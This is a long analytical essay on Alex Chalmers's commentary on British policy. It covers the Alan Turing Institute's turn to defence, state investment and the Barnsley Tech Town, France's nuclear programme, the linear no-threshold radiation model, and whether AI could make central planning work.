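Innes publicly defended the Turing by saying that it had begun as a data science institute and had to modernise because AI had advanced so far, which concedes part of the criticism. *How to reform a National AI Institute?*, a blog post of 23 July 2025, offered a fuller defence and describes plans to concentrate the Turing on defence and security as "simply asset stripping".

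The unsigned post is almost certainly by Crowcroft. Another post on the blog, *Jon's notes&answers for panel at Percom Perfail workshop on coping with failure*, gives the author's first name. Crowcroft's slides on the Turing's first ten years highlight the same work as the unsigned post, including "lean" language models, and both misspell the Aardvark weather model as "Aardvaak".

According to the post, the defence programme was always strong, but turning the institute into a defence laboratory would be impractical. Most of its staff would not be allowed to work there, and Britain doesn't have enough AI experts among its own citizens to replace them. Those who did qualify could earn three or four times as much at a technology company. The Turing would also lose commercial income, visiting students, and data whose owners need to know how researchers will use it. The remaining institute might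 be very good, but it would be "just another defense lab".

The post also responds to the complaint about consultancy, without naming Chalmers. Companies kept paying about £1 million a year each, so they presumably found the work useful. That is decent evidence of quality, but it doesn't address Chalmers's point that useful work for a bank is not necessarily a job for a national institute.

*How to reform a National AI Institute?* admits it has no real alternative and argues that nobody can predict where good ideas will come from. By December Crowcroft was clearer about what should have been different. He said the institute should have had its own building and computers, included every university from the start, and received secure funding of the kind France and Germany give their national institutes. He called the original set-up "daft", so he and Chalmers agree that the Turing was badly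 designed, but they disagree about whether its research was worth saving.

### Kyle's letter and the UnHerd article

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing demanding a shift to defence. No source shows that Kyle or the officials advising him drew on the essay. Others had made similar criticisms, some much earlier. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague had called for the institute's functions to be wound down, as Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* reported. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted it "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

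On 14 August Chalmers wrote in UnHerd that a well-funded defence technology institute was unlikely to emerge, and becoming less so. Ministers did not choose the Turing's chief executive or chair, and had no say in its strategy. EPSRC held most of the power, and the law stopped ministers from interfering in its funding decisions once they had approved UKRI's overall strategy, which ran until 2027. EPSRC had its own doubts about the Turing but did not want to appear to give in to politicians. The partner universities would defend their programmes, and the institute's leaders had told staff they had no plans to change its focus.

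The next day, the Turing publicly agreed to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported.

Chalmers was right about the law. A month later, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister Patrick Vallance still described the Turing to Parliament as "an independent organisation". But ministers didn't need formal powers to get a public commitment. Staff had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, and an organisation that relies on public money has to take such a threat seriously even if it would be difficult to carry out.

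The institute gave up less of its work than the headlines suggested. Times Higher Education reported that it promised to continue work on the environment and health where this served the government's aims and the institute's private funders. Chalmers had described Kyle's letter as an order to close most of the research programmes. In the passage quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025), Kyle made a milder request, that defence and security form "a core" of the institute's activities. Chalmers was therefore too pessimistic about whether the institute would change at all, but had good reason to doubt that it would become a defence institute.

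### The Turing since August 2025

Staff complained to the Charity Commission that August. Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that they accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and creating a toxic working environment. Innes resigned in September. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that employees wanted the rest of the leadership replaced too. Kyle had by then moved to another department. The chair, Doug Gurr, left the following April to lead the competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

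That month UKRI published the findings of another independent review. The panel recognised the Turing's scientific excellence but judged its value for money and its fit with national needs "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and asked the institute to bring back outside scientific advice. UKRI promised to help the new chief executive produce a plan by September 2026.

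A single mission is an obvious remedy for everythingism, although UKRI's account does not link it to Chalmers. In his essay, Chalmers suggested that CETaS might survive outside the Turing, whereas UKRI's panel wanted to rebuild the whole institute around the kind of work CETaS does.

By October 2026 the Turing had not narrowed itself that far. Its job advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* still listed environment and sustainability among its missions, alongside defence and fundamental AI research. The job is to lead a team that trains and tests British language models, so that the country depends less on foreign ones. The post is permanent, unlike the part-time fellowships Chalmers criticised, and pays up to £115,000. If the blog post was right about salaries, the Turing will struggle to compete with technology companies for candidates.

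A further assessment on 30 November found "positive progress" on value for money and judged that the institute was on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

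## State investment, nuclear power and central planning

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, ministers announced that American companies would invest £150 billion in Britain. Chalmers wrote about the announcement in a Chalmermagne post titled "Rearranging the deckchairs". In the opening lines, which Reletter reproduces, he compared the government's publicity during such visits to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, and credited the press releases to "Gov.UK GPT". The title implies a more serious complaint, that the deals did not address the country's underlying problems.

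Ministers said in the UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* that the money would create more than 7,600 jobs, from Belfast to the Midlands, and called it a vote of confidence in the economy. But £90 billion of it came from one investment firm, Blackstone, which pledged to invest over ten years in "assets", which can include existing buildings and companies.

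The number of jobs promised had little to do with the amount invested. The engineering company Amentum promised more than 3,000 jobs, about 40% of the total, from an investment of £150 million, a thousandth of the headline sum.

Parts of the package were substantial, though Chalmers had good reason to mock its presentation. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, put the investment in AI infrastructure at over £30 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. RUSI worried that Britain would come to depend on American technology companies and find them harder to regulate.

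### Barnsley and state stakes

Around April 2026, Chalmers wrote about Barnsley, a town in South Yorkshire, in "Running out of road". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had shared a BBC report about the town's status as Britain's first "Tech Town", which Chalmers said had "mystified and horrified" his Twitter timeline.

The UK government's *Barnsley becomes UK’s first government-backed Tech Town* describes an 18-month programme. Residents get free AI training at the local college, the hospital tests AI tools for check-in and triage, schools try teaching software, and small businesses get help with new technology. Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and Google support the scheme. Kendall argued in remarks published by the UK government that a town central to the last Industrial Revolution could lead the next one. In *Tech Town*, Narayan (2026), a minister in Kendall's department, told Parliament's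 science committee that the pilot would help tackle regional inequality and build trust in AI.

A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether AI helps a hospital or a school, but neither the announcement nor Narayan's letter includes a target for waiting times, exam results or jobs, so it will be hard to tell whether this one has worked. Barnsley is also an unusual town to learn from, because its council was among the first to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on a large scale, and it already had a digital campus with 33 businesses. The scheme has since grown, and the UK government has announced an "AI Career Launchpad" that gives students paid placements.

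In June, Chalmers responded to Peter Kyle's plan for the state to take "aggressive" stakes in fast-growing companies with "The definition of insanity". The title alludes to the saying that insanity is doing the same thing again and expecting a different result, so he presumably thought Britain had tried this before. Koopman (2026) reported in *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* that Kyle wanted to take more risks with public money to keep such companies in Britain. Ingham (2026) described the plan in *State to take ‘aggressive’ stakes in Britain’s fastest-growing firms, says Kyle* as an attempt to jump-start growth.

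The fullest official argument is in the government's reply to MPs, published in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). Ministers wrote that Britain is good at funding young companies, but that those companies struggle to find British money once they start to grow. The state-owned British Business Bank was therefore investing in them directly. *British Business Bank puts UK scale-ups in 'fifth gear'* (Young, 2026) reports that the bank had put more than £600 million into over 50 companies, about £12 million each, and was aiming for £400 million a year.

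The usual objection is that private investors may have had good reason to stay away. If expensive electricity or slow planning decisions make British companies less profitable, public investment doesn't fix the underlying problem. The state may also end up investing in the companies that other investors turned down. Neither side can yet point to results, because the bank made most of these investments within the past year or so.

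Political support for state stakes has grown since Chalmers wrote. In October, a parliamentary committee urged the government to take stakes in technology firms that had received public funding (Woollacott, 2026, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*). The committee complained that taxpayers were getting poor value from UKRI, which is a different argument from Kyle's. The following month, the Cabinet Office announced public investment in Fractile, which designs AI chips (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

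### How France built 40 reactors

Chalmers has been clearer about his alternative when writing about energy. In "The UK goes nuclear", probably from the autumn of 2025, he wrote that Britain's technology and climate policies contradicted each other and that only nuclear power could reconcile them. Data centres need a great deal of electricity day and night, while wind and solar output depends on the weather. Ministers partly agreed, since the state visit package included plans for up to 12 reactors, starting at Hartlepool.

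Chalmers's main evidence that a country can build reactors quickly is France's experience, which he described in *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (Works in Progress, 2025). France had a poor start. Its atomic energy commission wanted a reactor that ran on natural uranium and could also produce plutonium for weapons, but the state electricity company, EDF, came to prefer an American design, the pressurised water reactor, which it expected to be 20–30% cheaper. EDF won the argument only after Charles de Gaulle, who had insisted on a French design, left office in 1969.

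When the 1973 oil shock hit, France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil. Under the Messmer Plan, named after the prime minister, EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974 alone. The number in commercial operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s, although construction of many had begun in the 1970s. Each took about six years to build. In the 1970s, they cost between a third and a half as much as new American reactors, excluding interest.

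Chalmers puts this down largely to repetition. EDF ordered identical reactors in bulk for sites it had already checked. When engineers thought of an improvement, EDF usually saved it for the next series. Suppliers could see years of orders ahead, so they invested in specialised factories.

Local taxes also helped, because business taxes on a reactor went to the area that hosted it. Residents of Avoine, near the Chinon plant, paid a local property tax of 0.1%, compared with a regional average of 12%. Mayors lobbied for new plants. After voters in Golfech rejected a plant in a consultative referendum, EDF eventually agreed to pay the region 10 million francs a year during construction, and opposition eased.

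Chalmers describes serious faults in the programme. Planners expected demand for electricity to grow by 7% a year, and when it didn't, France had too many reactors. EDF also moved to bigger designs that were more complicated to build, and costs per unit of electricity doubled by the late 1990s, while in America they quadrupled. France then stopped ordering reactors for 13 years and lost much of its expertise. Its next one, Flamanville-3, finished 12 years late and €11 billion over budget.

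Chalmers recommends that other countries copy the single buyer, simpler regulation, local supply chains, fleets of identical reactors and payments to communities. His list leaves out some of the conditions that he says made the French programme possible. The French parliament had almost no say over nuclear policy, officials and EDF agreed safety standards in near-total secrecy, and opponents had few ways to go to court. Britain could copy the bulk orders and the local taxes but is much less likely to accept the secrecy. China built 22 reactors based on the French design, some in as little as five years, but that doesn't show that the method works in a country where opponents can sue.

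France itself may provide a better test. *France*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists six planned reactors of a single design, with a final investment decision due before the end of 2026.

### The radiation model

Chalmers has argued for simpler regulation in more detail than for any other part of this programme. In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (Works in Progress, 2025), he blamed much of the cost of nuclear power on the "linear no-threshold" model, which regulators around the world use to set radiation limits.

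The model holds that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer, however small the dose, and that the risk rises in proportion to it. Harm also adds up over time. A hundred doses of 1 millisievert (mSv), the usual unit for the effect of radiation on the body, are as dangerous as a single dose of 100 mSv. The calculation is simple:

extra risk = dose × a fixed risk per unit of dose

For low doses, radiation protection bodies use a figure of roughly 5 percentage points of extra cancer risk per 1,000 mSv. Applying that to doses in the article gives these results:

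| Exposure | Dose | Extra risk of cancer under the model |
|---|---|---|
| One CT scan | 10 mSv | 1 in 2,000 |
| A year of natural background radiation | 2–3 mSv | about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7,000 |
| A flight from New York to London | 0.04–0.08 mSv | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 250,000 |
| A year's saving from changes to a Welsh reactor | 0.0001 mSv | 1 in 200 million |

The last row is Chalmers's main example. GE Hitachi applied in 2013 to build reactors in Wales, using a design already running in Japan. Over four and a half years, the regulator demanded changes, including bulky filters on every ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine building. The company said the filters would reduce exposure during normal operation by 0.0001 mSv a year, about as much as a person gets from eating a banana. The regulator also wanted the ventilation to cope better with accidents, which Chalmers thought unnecessary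 because the design had a separate safety system for them.

British rules require companies to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator can insist on any measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Companies rarely challenge these demands, because they need a licence from the same regulator.

Chalmers rejects the biology behind the model as well as the rules. The geneticist Hermann Muller developed the model from experiments on fruit flies, mostly at doses far higher than people receive near a nuclear plant. Scientists later discovered that cells can repair damaged DNA, even when both strands break. If the body has time to repair itself, many small doses should do less harm than a single large one.

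He also cites studies of people exposed to radiation. Johns Hopkins University looked at the records of more than 372,000 American shipyard workers and found no increased cancer risk from radiation. In Taiwan, about 10,000 people lived in flats built with contaminated steel and received an average of 400 mSv, yet had lower overall cancer rates than expected. Parts of Kerala, in southern India, have more than ten times the normal background radiation but no excess of cancer.

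These studies are less decisive than they look. Chalmers himself notes that shipyard workers may be healthier than average. The predicted effect is also small: under the model, 400 mSv adds about 2 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk. A large share of people get cancer anyway, and much of the extra cancer would appear only decades later, so a study that finds no effect may be too small or too short to detect one. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture from 2025 makes the general point that a good statistical model needs good statistics, which are hard to get.

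The best evidence against Chalmers's view is INWORKS, a study of about 300,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States, which found that the risk of solid cancers rose with dose. Chalmers raises the serious objection that the workers with the lowest doses often had desk jobs and healthier lives, which could explain part of the difference. He also objects that the researchers subtracted background radiation, but this matters only if workers' background exposure tended to rise or fall with their dose at work.

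### The regulators' reply

Most radiation protection bodies do not claim to have proved the model at very low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which sets international standards, accepts that some cancers may have a threshold. It uses the model as a cautious basis for rules, but assumes that radiation received slowly does half as much harm. In 2007 it also warned against using the model to predict cancer cases from tiny doses across huge populations. In a passage quoted in the comments on Works in Progress' newsletter, the American regulator says it uses the model to build a regulatory framework and not "to assess the actual risk of low dose radiation".

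A member of the Irish government's advisory committee on radiation protection was much harsher in the same comments, calling the article "bad science" because every radiation protection body agrees that there is no safe dose. An unsigned reply, apparently from Chalmers, attributed that consensus to inertia and the difficulty of proving that something does no harm. The same writer later suggested compromising on a conservative threshold below which harm is very hard to detect.

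Another reader thought Chalmers had criticised the wrong thing, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the Welsh filters had protected 1,000 people for 60 years. Under the model, they would have prevented 0.0003 cancers. Even if preventing one cancer is worth £10 million, that justifies spending about £3,000. Someone who fully accepts the model can therefore still conclude that the filters were a waste of money if their only purpose was to reduce routine exposure.

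The larger problem therefore seems to be how regulators weigh costs, which governments could change without settling the biology. A letter published by Physics Today argues that officials need estimates of small risks across large populations so that they can weigh the costs of changes to nuclear plants. Chalmers apparently replied in the comments that, given what biologists knew at the time, the strict rules were probably inevitable once regulators had adopted the model. That may be true of the period, but biologists have learned more since then.

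Chalmers says regulatory changes in the 1970s raised the cost of American nuclear plants by 176%, but those changes included environmental reviews and emergency cooling rules as well as radiation limits. A new radiation model would leave many of them in place.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the model. Katy Huff, who ran nuclear energy policy under Joe Biden, criticised the order, and Breakthrough Journal's *The Public Confidence Game* replied that extreme caution damages public health and confidence in nuclear power. Huff also supports nuclear power, so the dispute is partly between supporters who disagree about how to win public trust.

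### The case for wind and solar

People who favour renewables object instead that nuclear power costs too much and arrives too late. The University of Oxford's *Britain's nuclear future* (2025) points to dramatic falls in the cost of wind and solar, which have led to huge growth in capacity worldwide. Thomas and Blowers (2024) call Britain's nuclear expansion "doomed", doubt that small reactors are the answer, and ask where the country could safely put new plants as the climate changes.

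Chalmers's own historical account partly supports them. He writes that Hinkley Point C in Somerset, Flamanville-3 and the latest American reactors cost many times more per unit of electricity than the last reactor of the old French programme. Nuclear power looks cheap when a country builds a fleet of reactors, but Britain would have to pay for several expensive ones before it found out whether it could bring costs down in the same way.

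However, the price of electricity from a wind farm doesn't include the cost of supplying power when the wind drops. A country that relies on renewables also needs storage, gas plants or imports, and some of France's neighbours get this backup from French reactors. This is a good reason to have some nuclear power, but it doesn't show that nuclear is the only solution. That depends on how quickly storage gets cheaper and whether Britain can keep its reactors within budget.

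### AI and central planning

In March 2026 the Cosmos Institute published Chalmers's "AI won't fix central planning", subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price". It addresses a much older argument about what a state can plan.

The essay concerns the economic calculation problem, which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised in 1920. A planner with a thousand tonnes of copper could use it for power cables, water pipes or motors, but needs to know which use is worth most after accounting for everything else each requires. In a market, companies bid for the copper. If cable makers need more of it, the price rises, and a pipe maker switches to plastic without needing to know why the price rose. If the state owns all the copper and all the factories, nobody bids, so there is no price to show what the copper is worth in other uses.

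Some socialists thought computers could solve this. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, compared the market to a pre-electronic computer and believed a modern machine could solve the equations in less than a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy, but the authorities refused to pay for it. Advanced AI has revived the idea. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI-run economy, attributes the failure of earlier planning mainly to people's inability to gather and process enough data. If that is correct, more capable machines should improve planning.

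Chalmers thinks this misunderstands Friedrich Hayek, the economist who did most to develop the case against planning. He reads Hayek as arguing that much useful knowledge is hard to put into words, so planners would need more than a faster way to move information to the centre. His example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. The manager notices the customer's posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, but couldn't list these cues afterwards. A bank could train an AI on recordings of such meetings, but people would still have decided what to record and what counted as trustworthy.

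Chalmers next argues that having information differs from acting on it. He borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that calms her baby, then realises that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had the materials at home but hadn't thought to make one herself, and entrepreneurs make money by noticing such opportunities.

His best argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's research found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record. Its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. A planner with perfect data on consumers in 1978 would not have found that demand, because the product helped create it.

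The essay also covers a more modest proposal from Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. They want AI agents to bargain on behalf of groups of consumers and pay companies for the benefit they deliver, rather than for subscriptions or hours of use. Chalmers replies that the AI would then have to decide what counts as a benefit, using criteria that most people would never see.

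Economists disagree about how much AI changes the debate over central planning. Daron Acemoglu (2023) wrote that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have "fundamentally changed the nature of the game". Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that machines cannot do economic calculation for us.

The strongest reply to Chalmers came from a reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog, who accepted that AI won't produce a fully planned economy but thought it could still make society far more centralised. The reader compared an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central planner, and individual cells do most of the body's work, but the body is much more centralised than the colony. AI could make the economy more like the body while leaving prices in place. Large companies already plan a great deal internally, which they can do because they buy and sell at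 prices set outside the company.

The same reader attacked Chalmers's remark that AI is good at chess but "falters in complicated social reasoning games", noting that similar predictions have proved wrong. Chalmers had already conceded one example. Polanyi, the philosopher he relies on for the idea of unspoken knowledge, thought that no theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. AI could easily replace the bank manager's skill too. The Walkman argument is safer because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. A very capable AI could also invent products, but it would have to sell them to find out whether people wanted them, and it would need prices to tell whether they were worth what they cost to make.

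Chalmers ends by putting the burden of proof on the planners, arguing that a society that dismantled its price system would be making an irreversible bet on machines that nobody has built. His argument doesn't depend on Mises or Hayek having conclusively shown why planning is impossible in principle, which Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues neither did. It is a strong reason not to abolish markets but a weaker one against gradual centralisation, which a government could try in one industry and abandon if it failed.
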